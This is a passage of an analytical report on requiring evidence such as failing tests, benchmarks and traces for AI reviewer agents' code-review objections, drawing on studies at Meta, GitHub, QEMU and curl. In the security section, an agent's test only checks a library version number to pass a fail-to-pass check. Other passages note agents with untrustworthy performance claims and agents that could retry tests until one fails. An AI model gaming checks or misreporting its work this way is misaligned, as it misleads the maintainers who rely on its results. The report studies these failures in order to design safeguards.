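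Such problems make software harder to change even if no user ever notices them. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two versions of a system that did the same job but differed in structure. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the worse version and 36% longer to fix its errors. Mäntylä and Lassenius add that the value of finding these defects depends on how long the software will be used. A team can ignore them in a script it will delete next week, but needs somebody to look for them in a product it will extend for ten years.

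A reviewer can still support a design objection by naming an existing helper or citing a written convention. Zhang and colleagues found a human reviewer on the Lightning-AI project who asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB`, to match the rest of the code. An agent could not have learned this convention from the change alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that projects write such rules down in files that agents read. Reviewer agents could also cite these files.

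A reviewer could also attach a working alternative. Reviewer C might submit a patch that deletes `last_page`, calls the helper instead and passes all the project's tests. This would show the author that the replacement works on the tested inputs and how much code it removes. A claim like "this module will be difficult to extend" is much harder to support because nobody has written the extension yet, so most objections of that kind will have to remain advice.

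### Security

A failing test can express some security objections. If a shop's website shows one customer's invoice to another, a test can log in as the second customer, request the invoice and check that the site refuses. Other security objections have no failure for a test to show. For example, a program that protects its passwords with a weak method, or keeps a secret key in its source code, behaves normally until someone steals the data.

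A test can show some vulnerabilities only by carrying out an attack. Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, measured how often an agent could write such a test. They ran their system, PoVSmith, on 33 pairs of a Java application and a library it used that had a known vulnerability. An agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex first looked for public methods in the application that led to the vulnerable library code. It then had to write a *proof-of-vulnerability test*, which calls one of those methods with malicious input and shows the harmful behaviour.

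One of the libraries, dom4j, reads and writes XML documents. The vulnerable version accepts `element>name` as the name of an element, which lets an attacker tamper with the document. The agent's test sent this name through an application's phone book and failed because dom4j accepted it instead of raising an exception.

| Type of attack | Tests attempted | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
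| Denial of service (making a program hang or crash) | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Directory traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Remote code execution (running the attacker's code on the victim's machine) | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Other | 49 | 41 | 84% |
| Total | 152 | 84 | 55% |

The agent knew which vulnerability to exploit and had a working test from the library to imitate, which is more help than a reviewer usually gets. Yet it succeeded in only 3 of 30 attempts at remote code execution, which is often the most dangerous type of vulnerability. A strict rule requiring a failing test could therefore exclude many of the objections a team would most want to hear.

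But some tests may have been unsuccessful because the application was safe. In 37 of the 68 unsuccessful tests, the vulnerable behaviour never appeared. Kanchi and colleagues infer that the developers had either patched the problem locally or used the library in a way that an attacker couldn't exploit. If so, an objection that those applications were vulnerable would have been false, and the rule would have correctly excluded it. Without these 37 cases, the success rate is 84 out of 115, or 73%. The other 31 unsuccessful tests did not compile, failed for an unrelated reason, or never delivered the malicious input to the right place.

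One unsuccessful test also shows how the structural loophole works in security. Fastjson, a JSON library, had a flaw that allowed remote code execution in versions before 1.2.83. The agent's test called the application, then checked the library's version number and raised an exception reporting a vulnerability if the version was older than 1.2.83. It never showed that an attacker could run code. Such a test fails with the old library and passes with the new one, so a fail-to-pass check would accept it.

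Kanchi and colleagues caught this by reading the test, and they stepped through some others in a debugger. Language models were much less reliable. When GPT-5.1 judged the tests from their code and logs, it was right 68% of the time. Of the 103 tests it approved, 69 were genuine, and it reported high confidence in every verdict. A team that lets a model decide whether a security test proves anything should expect many mistakes.

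When an attack is too hard or too dangerous to run, a reviewer can supply a *data-flow trace*, which lists the steps an attacker-controlled value takes to reach a dangerous operation, such as a database command. The trace gives the line of code for each step, so another agent or a person can check it.

PoVSmith's first stage listed the method calls that lead from the application to the library. Of its 216 call paths, 207 were correct, but the agent produced a working attack from only 55% of the methods it had correctly identified. A correct path shows that the application can reach the dangerous code, but code along the way may still reject every malicious input. A call path is therefore enough evidence to require the author to add a check or explain why none is needed, but not enough to call the code exploitable.

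### Performance

An ordinary test passes if the code produces the right answer, no matter how slowly. To support a claim that a change made a program slower, the reviewer has to run the same work on the parent version and the changed version and compare the times.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite claim, that a change makes a program faster, which needs the same comparison. Of 1,262 performance fixes that coding agents had proposed to open-source projects, only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) lists the support that agents describe in their pull requests: benchmarks, profiling (recording where a program spends its time), reasoning about the code without running it, and informal local tests. It warns that the agents' accounts may not be trustworthy.

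Qi and colleagues reran some of the fixes to check the claims. Among fixes that projects had rejected, 23 included a measurement and would run, and only 6 of those claims held up. A claim held up if the improvement was at least half as large as stated, so a claimed doubling of speed had to reach 1.5 times. The researchers ran each version only three times and had to construct the workload themselves in 16 cases, so some of the claims that failed may be true under different conditions. They tested 30 merged fixes more thoroughly, and 18 of those claims held up. The system should therefore run a reviewer's benchmark itself, as it does with any other test.

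#### Noise

The same program can take a different time on every run, because the operating system is busy with other work or the data is no longer in the processor's fast memory. If run times have a standard deviation of σ, and the old and new versions each run *n* times, the difference between their averages is uncertain by about σ√(2/*n*). For σ = 5%, this is about 4% with three runs and 1.3% with thirty, so thirty runs would clearly reveal a 10% slowdown. For σ = 30%, the uncertainty is still nearly 8% after thirty runs, and a 10% slowdown could easily be due to chance.

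This formula assumes the runs are independent, which real measurements often aren't. Qi and colleagues cite work showing that the size of a program's environment settings, or the order in which a tool joins its compiled parts, can reverse an apparent speed-up. They also cite a study in which researchers using rented cloud computers could detect a 10% slowdown only by running both versions on the same machine in random order.

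Statistical tests help separate real differences from noise, but retries weaken them, as they do the rest of the acceptance check. If each benchmark has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a slowdown, a reviewer that tries 20 independent benchmarks on a harmless change has a 64% chance of finding at least one false slowdown. Rerunning the benchmark that showed the slowdown from scratch would expose most of these false results.

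#### Input size

A benchmark can also miss a real slowdown because its input is too small. For an input of size *n*, one method might take about *n*³ steps and another about *n*². At *n* = 4, they take about 64 and 16 steps, and both finish almost instantly. At *n* = 1,000, the first takes about a billion steps and the second about a million.

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, found this problem throughout four collections of programming tasks. Each task came with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on 1,538 tasks, using the collections' own test inputs. Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions, about 6%, were measurably faster. The researchers examined 308 of the rest by hand and found no meaningful improvement in 99. The other 209 did contain one, but the tests didn't put enough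 load on the program to reveal it.

They then had agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o write more demanding tests. Depending on the model, these exposed a difference in 24% or 25% of 1,345 tasks where the original tests had found none. If about two thirds of those tasks contained a real improvement, as in the hand-checked sample, the new tests exposed a little over a third of the improvements. Both models are old, and current ones may do better. But if a reviewer had the same difficulty writing tests, a hard rule would discard most of the reviewer's correct objections about speed.

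#### Thresholds

A performance test also needs a limit beyond which it fails. In cal.com, an appointment-booking program, an agent rewrote a function that took about 6 seconds to process hundreds of date ranges and reported that it now took 70 milliseconds. It added a test that fails if the function takes more than 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. Such a limit works because the old and new times are so far apart. If the function normally takes 70 milliseconds, random variation will rarely push it past 1 second, but it could become 14 times slower before the test failed.

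A fixed time limit also depends on the machine, so for review it is better to run both versions together and limit the ratio of their running times. For example, the change may take at most 1.2 times as long as the parent. The team should choose that number before the review, because a reviewer that sets its own limit can turn any measurable difference into a failure.

A reviewer can sometimes count operations instead of timing them. If a page lists 50 orders and fetches each customer separately, it may send 51 requests to the database when two would do. A test can count the requests, and the count is the same on every machine. With 100 orders it would rise to 101, which shows that the problem grows with the data. Tests can often count memory allocations and network calls too, but the reviewer still has to explain why the extra work matters.

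Even a careful benchmark may measure something users never experience. For a tool called Thoth, an agent delayed some slow imports and reported that one module now loaded in 13 milliseconds instead of 170. The maintainer closed the pull request, replying that "there is always an INIT", meaning that every session would run the delayed imports anyway. No benchmark of module loading could have settled his objection, which was to the choice of workload.

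### Concurrency

A concurrency bug appears only when parts of a program running at the same time act in a certain order. For example, two customers might both see the last concert ticket and buy it. If a bug like this appears once in 1,000 runs, a reviewer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The best evidence is a test that forces the harmful order. It pauses the first purchase after the program has checked for a free ticket, completes the second, and then lets the first continue. A correct program refuses one of the purchases, and the test reliably fails on a program that accepts both. However, the reviewer needs a way to pause the program at the right moment, and must not create an order that could never occur.

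If that isn't possible, the system can run the test many times on both the change and the parent version and compare the number of failures. Twelve failures in 10,000 runs on the change, against none on the parent, is good evidence even though the test passes more than 99% of the time.

Another option is a *race detector*, a tool that reports when two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. It can reveal a fault even on a run where the program gives the right answer. But it covers only the code that ran, and it would probably miss the ticket bug if each database operation were properly coordinated. Under a hard rule, the objections most likely to disappear are those about rare orders of execution that the reviewer has worked out by reading the code but cannot force in a test.

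### Accepting other kinds of evidence

A team that wants to keep some of these objections can accept other kinds of evidence for them, as long as it is clear about how much each kind establishes.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark against the parent version | The change is slower for this work on this machine | Whether users do such work, and whether the delay matters |
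| Cited rule or specification | The requirement existed before the review | Whether the reviewer has read it correctly, and whether it still makes sense |
| Data-flow trace | Untrusted input has a route to a dangerous operation | Whether any harmful input can get through |
| Alternative patch | Another version passes the same tests | Whether it is better, and how it handles untested inputs |
| Human judgement | A person with responsibility for the code wants the change | Whether another reviewer would agree |

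Comments that cite a project rule are the easiest of these to check. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the project's documentation, which at least stops a reviewer from inventing a rule. A person may still need to decide whether the code breaks the rule, which is easy for "public functions must have a description" and difficult for "keep modules simple".

Matching the evidence to the kind of objection also keeps a reviewer from relabeling its objection as an exempt kind to avoid providing evidence. If performance objections require a benchmark and security objections require a trace, relabeling only changes which evidence the reviewer must provide.

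Some objections will rest only on an experienced reader's opinion, and that is sometimes enough. Qi and colleagues describe a change to ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's framework for building websites, in which Copilot reduced one component's memory use. The maintainer noted that the component had no benchmark but judged the difference straightforward to review as long as the tests passed, and the project merged the change.

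People also make false objections. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a study of 130 code inspections in which 22% of the findings were false positives. But a maintainer usually knows the project's history and plans and can weigh a design objection against them, which a test cannot do. Maintainers have limited time, though. Claude Code wrote about seven comments per pull request in the c-CRAB experiment, and few maintainers would want to judge them all. For each change, a team could let the reviewer agent send a person one or two objections that have no failing test, so the agent would have to choose the ones it considers most important.

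## Failing tests raised against code changes at Meta

Since September 2025, Meta has run software that writes tests intended to fail on its engineers' code changes. It has had to choose which failing tests a person should look at, in systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code. Becker and colleagues, who work on the software, published their results in January 2026.

A generator writes the tests, so no reviewer agent is defending an objection. But as under an evidence rule, the author faces a claim that the change broke something, backed by a test that passes on the parent version and fails on the changed one.

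The system runs overnight on spare computing capacity. A separate model flags the previous day's riskiest changes, and the system tests only those. Harman and colleagues estimate that the first human response to a change typically takes about eight hours, which makes the delay less important.

### Two ways to make a change fail

Both of Meta's methods borrow from *mutation testing*, in which testers plant small faults in a program and see whether the tests detect them.

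The simpler method, which Meta calls "dodgy diff", treats the change as the planted fault. A model has to write a test that passes on the parent version and fails on the change, and any difference in behaviour is enough. Suppose a developer fixes `last_page` by making it round up. A test asserting that `last_page(11, 5)` equals 2 passes on the old code and fails on the new code. This test meets the method's requirement, although it would block a bug fix.

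The *intent-aware* method starts from the purpose of the change, which a model infers from the code, the title and the summary. It then takes four steps:

1. The model lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong.
2. It plants each of those faults in the parent version.
3. It writes tests that pass on the parent version and fail on the faulty copies.
4. The system runs those tests on the real change.

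For the `last_page` repair, the model might identify the risk that rounding up would add an extra page when the items fit exactly. It would plant that fault and write a test asserting that `last_page(10, 5)` equals 2. A correct repair passes this test, but one that just adds 1 to the old result returns 3 and fails.

The table compares these methods with Meta's existing test generators, which work from the parent version of the code, without access to the change. A weak catch does not necessarily reveal a real bug.

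| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test that passes on the parent version | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Only tests that run previously untested code | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | not published |
| Only tests that detect a fault planted in the parent version | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
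| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Showing the code change to the model made little difference by itself. Dodgy diff produced a weak catch for 4.0% of changes, compared with 3.6% for the first method in the table. Also telling the model the purpose of the change nearly doubled that share. But Becker and colleagues don't report how many real bugs each method found, so false alarms may account for some of the intent-aware method's lead.

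InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) overstates these figures by presenting a fourfold increase in weak catches as a fourfold increase in bugs found. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Across Meta's two new methods combined, 3.8% of tests were weak catches, about four times the rate in the second and third rows but only twice the rate in the first.

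A weak catch is also a poor guide to whether people will accept a change. The intent-aware method's catch rate was 17% for changes that reviewers had accepted and about 11% for changes that were abandoned, reverted or sent back for more work. With dodgy diff, the rate was about 11% for both groups. Becker and colleagues suggest that abandoned changes are often unfinished, which leaves fewer differences for a test to detect. Even so, a team that blocked every change with a weak catch would mostly have blocked changes its reviewers had accepted.

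### What the engineers confirmed

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the Meta team took 41 failing tests to the engineers whose changes had triggered them. Eight of the tests (19.5%) revealed real bugs. After analysing each case, the team concluded that four of the bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers responded to two of the other four by adding protective code and to the last two by abandoning their changes.

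One passage of the paper gives 7 bugs instead of 8, but 19.5% of 41 is 8. The sample is small, so the long-run rate could plausibly be between 10% and 34%. The share of serious bugs is even less certain. Becker and colleagues expect 5% to 20% of ordinary bugs to be serious, and they attribute the higher share in this sample to testing only risky changes.

The 19.5% also overstates how often a failing test reveals a bug, because the team had already selected these 41. Its experienced members read through weak catches and approached an engineer only when they found one convincing. They analysed 600 weak catches in October and November, and Becker and colleagues describe nearly all of them as false alarms.

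A reviewer agent might do better than Meta's generator because it usually writes a test after noticing something suspicious, whereas the generator writes tests for every risky change. But the agent might do worse if it keeps writing tests until one fails.

An academic system with a similar design had more success. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ORION on 1,459 recently merged changes to four Python projects. ORION issued 28 warnings, and the researchers could still reproduce 19 of them on the latest code. They judged nine of those to be bugs, and maintainers have confirmed eight. One was in NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, where a function matched the nodes of two networks correctly but returned the matches in the wrong direction. Rules and a language model had filtered the warnings beforehand,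 but no person had.

But ORION did much worse on a benchmark of 154 changes, half of which had introduced a known bug. It wrongly flagged 34 of the 77 harmless changes. At that rate, it would have raised more than 600 warnings in the larger study, and it is unclear why it raised only 28. Fu and colleagues recommend using ORION as an assistant that cannot block a change.

### Why most of the failures were false alarms

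Every weak catch had passed on the parent version, so the false alarms at Meta show which kinds of bad tests that check can miss. Becker and colleagues list the patterns they found but don't report how common each was.

Many of the tests were badly built, often because of a faulty mock. Suppose a code change makes a checkout page request a currency as well as an amount from the payment service. A test whose mock supplies only the amount would pass before the change and fail after it, even if the page works with the real service. Other tests had faulty code for supplying their inputs.

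Some tests depended on details that no user would notice. They called a program's private methods, required table entries to appear in a fixed order, or used *reflection*, which lets code inspect a program's internal structure. Reorganising working code can break any of these tests without introducing a bug.

Infrastructure caused other failures, many of which should disappear when the test runs again in a fresh environment.

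In the remaining cases, the engineer had changed the behaviour on purpose. A method might now return a different type of value, or the engineer might have added a placeholder that raises a "not implemented" error.

A team using an evidence rule could screen out some of these tests automatically. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a system that discards any test that calls a function whose name begins with an underscore, which Python programmers use to mark internal functions. A similar program could reject tests that use reflection or count method calls, but it could not recognise an intended change, because that depends on what the programmer wanted.

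### Sorting the failures automatically

Meta uses two kinds of *assessor* to decide which weak catches are worth a person's time. One applies fixed rules based on the patterns above. It also has rules for identifying promising failures, and most of these check for a mismatch between the failure and the purpose of the change. For example, if an engineer says that a change only removes unused code, any difference in behaviour is suspicious. A value that switches from true to false is also suspicious if nobody edited the expression that defines it.

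The other kind of assessor uses language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model receives the test, the failure, the change and its inferred purpose, then rates the chance of an unexpected bug as high, medium or low. The system takes the median rating. It also prompts Llama for a yes-or-no answer and uses the probability Llama assigned to that answer as a measure of confidence.

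Discarding the weak catches with the lowest model scores reduced human review by about 70%. The model-based assessors were more than 98% precise at identifying false alarms, but Becker and colleagues warn readers not to give this figure much weight. If 98 of every 100 failures are false alarms, an assessor that calls every failure a false alarm is right 98% of the time but finds no bugs. Becker and colleagues consider the 70% reduction more important, and believe they discarded no real bugs in achieving it.

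The two kinds of assessor agreed no more often than chance. Becker and colleagues argue that they may respond to different clues, and support this by comparing scores for changes that reviewers accepted with scores for those that were not accepted. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in five of six comparisons for dodgy-diff tests, but in only one of six for intent-aware tests. So there is little evidence that the assessors work on intent-aware tests, the more productive method, although the smaller sample may have hidden a real effect.

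### Asking about behaviour instead of showing a test

Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss the Meta team's questions about changed behaviour, and they looked at the test code only if the change surprised them.

At five minutes each, the 33 unconfirmed alarms would have taken the engineers less than three hours in total, which is little time for eight bugs. This total excludes the hours the Meta team spent reading failures to choose the 41 alarms, and it relies on the engineers' own estimate of a few minutes per alarm.

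The time needed to answer an objection affects whether it is worth raising. Suppose one kind of objection takes ten seconds to answer and reveals a bug one time in five, so finding each bug takes about 50 seconds. If another kind takes an hour and is right half the time, each bug takes two hours. Becker and colleagues apply this reasoning in their rules, which score a promising failure higher if it would be easy to dismiss. A team could rank a reviewer agent's objections in the same way.

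Meta (2026) adds in a February post on its engineering blog that these tests are never merged into the codebase, so a wrong test cannot remain after the review. Meta recommends the method for code written by agents but gives no new figures.

### Whether an author agent could answer the question

An author agent whose instructions don't mention the behaviour in question can leave a real bug in place because it thinks the behaviour is intended, or undo correct work because it mistakes an intended change for a bug.

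Pradel measured both mistakes on 164 differences in behaviour that Testora's tests had exposed in Python projects. Pradel judged 139 of them intended, then gave a model each test, its output before and after the change, the code, and anything the developers had written about the change. The model had to classify each difference as intended or unintended by the developers.

When Pradel asked GPT-4o-mini only whether each difference was intended, it correctly labelled 91% of the unintended differences but mislabelled about half of the intended ones. An author agent acting on those answers would have undone a lot of correct work.

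Pradel then had the model answer five questions:

- Is the difference noteworthy, or is it only a change in wording or formatting?
- Could randomness explain it?
- Does the test use only the project's public functions?
- Does the test give those functions valid inputs?
- Does the difference match the developer's intention?

Testora reported a difference as unintended only if all five answers supported that. The share of intended differences that it mislabelled fell to about 8%, but it now missed 40% of the unintended ones. Only the last question depends on knowing the author's intention. An author agent can investigate the other four using the code and documentation, so it could reject many bad tests without knowing exactly what the change was for.

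GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models should do better. Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code with the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 on their 154 changes. It flagged 32 of the 77 changes that had introduced a bug and 13 of the 77 harmless ones. Its task was harder in one respect, because it had to judge a whole change without a failing test pointing to the problem. Neither experiment tested an agent on its own code. Such an agent might remember useful details or defend its mistakes, as Sonnet did when it dismissed the failing test in the qutebrowser case.

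An agent that infers the purpose of a change from the code may also mistake a bug for intended behavior. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that regression test generators generally treat a change as correct, and repair or discard any test that fails on it. An author agent could make the same mistake if it reads its own code to work out what the change was meant to do.

A team could reduce this risk by having the author agent state its intentions before it sees any objection. It could use ORION's format of two lists, one of behaviours that should stay the same and one of behaviours that should change. Fu and colleagues give an example from yt-dlp, a video downloader, in which a change was supposed to handle posts whose embedded video link no longer worked. Under ORION's lists, those posts should now use another file, and posts with working links should download as before. A test of the second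 behaviour failed because the new check also rejected working links. The lists already covered those downloads, so nobody had to ask whether the author had meant to break them.

The lists are more useful for writing tests than for judging the results. When Fu and colleagues had the model write tests directly from the code change, without the lists or the analysis behind them, the share of bug-introducing changes that ORION caught fell from 64% to 26%. When they withheld the lists and the stated purpose only from the final judgement, the share fell to 61%, which could be chance. A reviewer agent should therefore get the author's lists before it writes its tests.

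Even a reliable answer about whether a change in behaviour was intended doesn't show whether the code is wrong. Testora found 30 changes with unintended effects, and 11 of those effects were accidental bug fixes. In pandas, a data analysis library, a change meant to speed up grouping also stopped a crash that happened when some values were missing. A test that expected the crash would have passed on the parent version and failed on the change, and the author could truthfully have said the difference was unintended. If an author agent had responded by restoring the old behaviour, it would have brought the bug back.

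## Projects that require proof from bug reporters

Meta's engineers saw only the failing tests that colleagues had picked for them. Projects that accept bug reports from the public often have nobody to do that sorting, and anyone with a language model can now send them a convincing report within minutes. Some projects have responded with their own versions of the evidence rule. The reporters are people, though many pass on AI-written reports, and the maintainers are in much the same position as an author agent facing a reviewer's objections.

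### GitHub's bug bounty

GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs a *bug bounty programme*, which pays outsiders who find security flaws in its service. In May 2026 Jarom Brown, a product security engineer at GitHub, announced that a complete submission must include a working proof of concept that demonstrates real exploitation and a concrete security impact. A submission is incomplete if the reporter writes that a flaw "could lead to" some harm but doesn't show that it does.

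Brown said that submissions had grown across the industry over the previous year, partly because AI tools had made it easier to look for flaws. He welcomed the extra searching, but a growing number of reports had no proof of concept, described attacks that didn't hold up when checked, or repeated findings that GitHub had already listed as ineligible. Other companies had closed their programmes over the same problem. Brown doesn't object to AI tools if the person submitting the report has reproduced the result. He also wants reports kept short, because padding makes the finding harder to see and slows down *triage*, which means deciding which reports deserve attention.

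This requirement is stricter than the hard rule for code review because the reporter has to demonstrate harm as well as a failure. GitHub relaxes it slightly by giving merchandise instead of money for reports that show no significant security impact but still lead to a fix in the code or documentation.

GitHub closes reports in its ineligible categories as "Not Applicable", which may lower the reporter's Signal. Signal is a track-record score on HackerOne, the platform that hosts GitHub's programme.

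Two months later, GitHub (2026) said its queue was growing and tightened the rules again. From 27 July, a critical flaw reported through the public programme earns $10,000. It used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). An invitation-only tier pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, and reporters can qualify with, for example, one critical finding or seven low-severity ones. Reporters whose Signal is below a threshold can submit up to four reports while they establish a record.

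GitHub has not published the share of reports that were valid before and after May, so the effect of the proof requirement is unknown. The queue kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the requirement, and some of the growth could also come from valid reports. GitHub introduced the July limit to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports", which suggests that the May rule had not stopped them. Somebody still has to open each report to find out whether its proof works, whereas a team of agents can have its system do this check.

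Junk reports also affect good reporters. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher, as saying he couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that failed to distinguish him from someone with no credibility. It also describes his complaint that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. GitHub's invitation-only tier promises faster responses to researchers like him.

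GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes one case that hints at how agents respond to an announced rule. AutoGPT, an open-source project, warned agents that it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template. The maintainers built the software to do this but found they didn't need to run it, because the agents followed the template. However, filling in a template is much easier than proving a bug. When Zhao and colleagues asked ordinary coding agents for proofs, the agents supplied them for most of the false reports too. An announced evidence rule may therefore produce more tests without making objections more accurate.

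### When the failure is real but may not matter

QEMU is a program that imitates a whole computer in software, and many companies use it to run several virtual machines on one physical machine. Its developers have long asked bug reporters for exact versions, command lines and a simple test case, and in 2026 they began to get them. Reports written with AI usually include at least a test case and an example command to run it, according to *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026), but triage has not become easy.

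Bennée, a QEMU developer, gives the example of a report nearly 4,000 words long about *migration*, in which QEMU moves a virtual machine to another host by sending its state as a stream of data. The report includes a test harness, written from scratch, that tampers with the stream. The receiving copy of QEMU then aborts. Bennée says it takes a while to work out from the text that the report claims nothing more.

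The harness triggers a real failure, but it also creates the conditions for it. An attacker would need to tamper with the stream, and a program that stops when it receives junk may be behaving acceptably. Bennée finds it hard to tell whether the bug is critical. The text seems persuasive to him, and he expects a migration expert will have to read it and give an opinion.

A reviewer agent that raised this objection could satisfy most of the acceptance check, because the test runs the real program, fails reliably, and fails for the stated reason. But the test doesn't show how serious the failure is. Under a hard rule, the objection might block a change as firmly as a bug that loses customers' data would. A team therefore needs to decide separately whether a proven failure is important enough to hold up the code.

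Brown describes a similar problem at GitHub. Many reports are well written and technically accurate but misunderstand where the *security boundary* lies, the point at which GitHub becomes responsible for stopping an attack. For example, a reporter may show that checking out a malicious repository can run its scripts on the user's computer. The demonstration works, but Git is designed to behave this way, and GitHub holds users responsible for deciding whether to trust a repository.

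Projects can settle some of these disputes in advance by writing the boundary down. QEMU's developers exclude one large component, which translates instructions written for other kinds of processor, because it wasn't designed to withstand attacks. Under their policy, a proof against that component may reveal an ordinary bug but not a security flaw. GitHub's Security Lab, which looks for flaws in other people's software, has its agents record a program's entry points and intended behaviour before they search for bugs. Peter Stöckli, a researcher there, explains in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that a library may be meant to provide a method that executes commands. Such a method is a vulnerability only if the execution is an unintended side effect, and it is exploitable only if untrusted data can reach it. A reviewer agent could consult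 a similar document before writing a test.

#### Too many valid reports

A proof requirement also does little to limit the number of reports once AI tools can write the proofs. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues with QEMU within a few minutes. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern parts of the code with too few maintainers. Volunteers have triaged these issues, but Bennée doubts that anyone will look at them further.

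Many reports are duplicates, and requiring proof would not filter them out, because each person who finds the same bug could supply a valid proof. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Organisations that check their findings also receive duplicates. Anthropic, the AI company, keeps a public register of vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models. In November, 1,654 of the register's 7,349 entries were duplicates, according to an analysis in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

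Reviewer agents running on the same model are likely to repeat one another's objections. If two objections come with different tests and one small repair makes both tests pass, the objections probably describe the same defect, and the author agent needs to deal with it only once.

Bennée asks reporters to cut speculation and to rewrite any elaborate harness using QEMU's existing test framework. A maintainer who knows the framework can then more easily see what unusual conditions the test creates. Bennée would also like a proposed patch, since a patch often explains the problem better than the description. He suggests that if the patch turns into a huge redesign, the model may have misunderstood how the program works. Reviewer agents could follow the same advice, although a reviewer's patch might repeat any mistake in its test.

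Some maintainers don't want the proof. A reader called devdanzin, who uses AI to find bugs in Python extensions, described adapting reports to maintainers' requests, which included removing the reproducers and listing the things to fix. The comment was part of an LWN discussion that began with jorgegv (2026), *Maintainer input and code review*.

### Why curl's improvement is hard to explain

curl is a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, spent much of 2025 complaining about junk reports to its bug bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on his blog, he recalls that the junk became so intense that the project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. It also left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub and by email. Those channels worked less well than expected, so in March curl went back to HackerOne, but it no longer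 paid for reports.

The reports then improved. Stenberg wrote in April that *slop*, the usual name for low-quality AI output, was no longer a problem. The number of reports had risen, and a larger share described real vulnerabilities than in 2024, before the flood began. Almost every report still involved AI to some degree.

It is hard to tell how much curl's new policy improved the reports, because the project changed both the payments and the reporting channel within a few weeks, while the models that reporters used were also getting better. Ending the payments gave people hoping for quick money less reason to send unchecked reports, as Stenberg had hoped. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, dates the wider shift from poor reports to an excess of good ones to spring 2026. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure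 Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), he connects it with the release of stronger models to security researchers.

QEMU's experience supports his explanation. The number of reports it received began to rise sharply around March, which Bennée also links to better models, and the reports became more plausible over time. QEMU didn't change its security reporting process until June. If reports were improving at projects with different policies, better tools probably account for at least some of the improvement at curl, though nobody can tell how much.

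The results alone can't show whether requiring proof made accepted reports more accurate. In the earlier worked example, the acceptance check raised a poor reviewer's precision from 30% to 72%. A project with no check would also reach 72% if better tools made 72% of its reporters' claims correct. If a project introduced the check while the tools were improving, its results would combine both effects. The rule might also change which reports arrive, because people with weak claims may not submit them.

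Better models have not removed the problem either. On 6 November, Stenberg said that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing and had analysed 34 of them. Of those 34, 19 (56%) were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. A sample this small from a single sender is weak evidence about curl's other reports, but it shows that maintainers still have to reject many claims found with strong models.

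These cases show that an evidence rule is workable. GitHub can require a proof of concept from the public and still keep its programme open and attract reports. But a submission can meet the requirement and still waste a maintainer's time if it uses an unrealistic harness, relies on an attack outside the security boundary or duplicates an earlier report. We can't tell from these cases how many false reports the rule removes or how many real bugs it causes projects to miss, because no project held everything else constant.

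Without running a full experiment, a project could estimate how many real bugs the rule causes it to miss by investigating a random sample of the reports it would normally close for lack of proof. A team of agents could make this estimate more easily, since it can keep every rejected objection and compare the list with the bugs that turn up later.

### Checking reports before sending them

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have tried making the sender of a bug report responsible for checking it. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

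Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities is also called MDASH. According to InfoQ (2026), it uses separate agents to scan code, debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit what remains. The last step is similar to an evidence rule because it tests whether an attacker could use the flaw in practice.

In the pilot, a Microsoft model did the first scan and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese press account. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent an average of about two days on each project.

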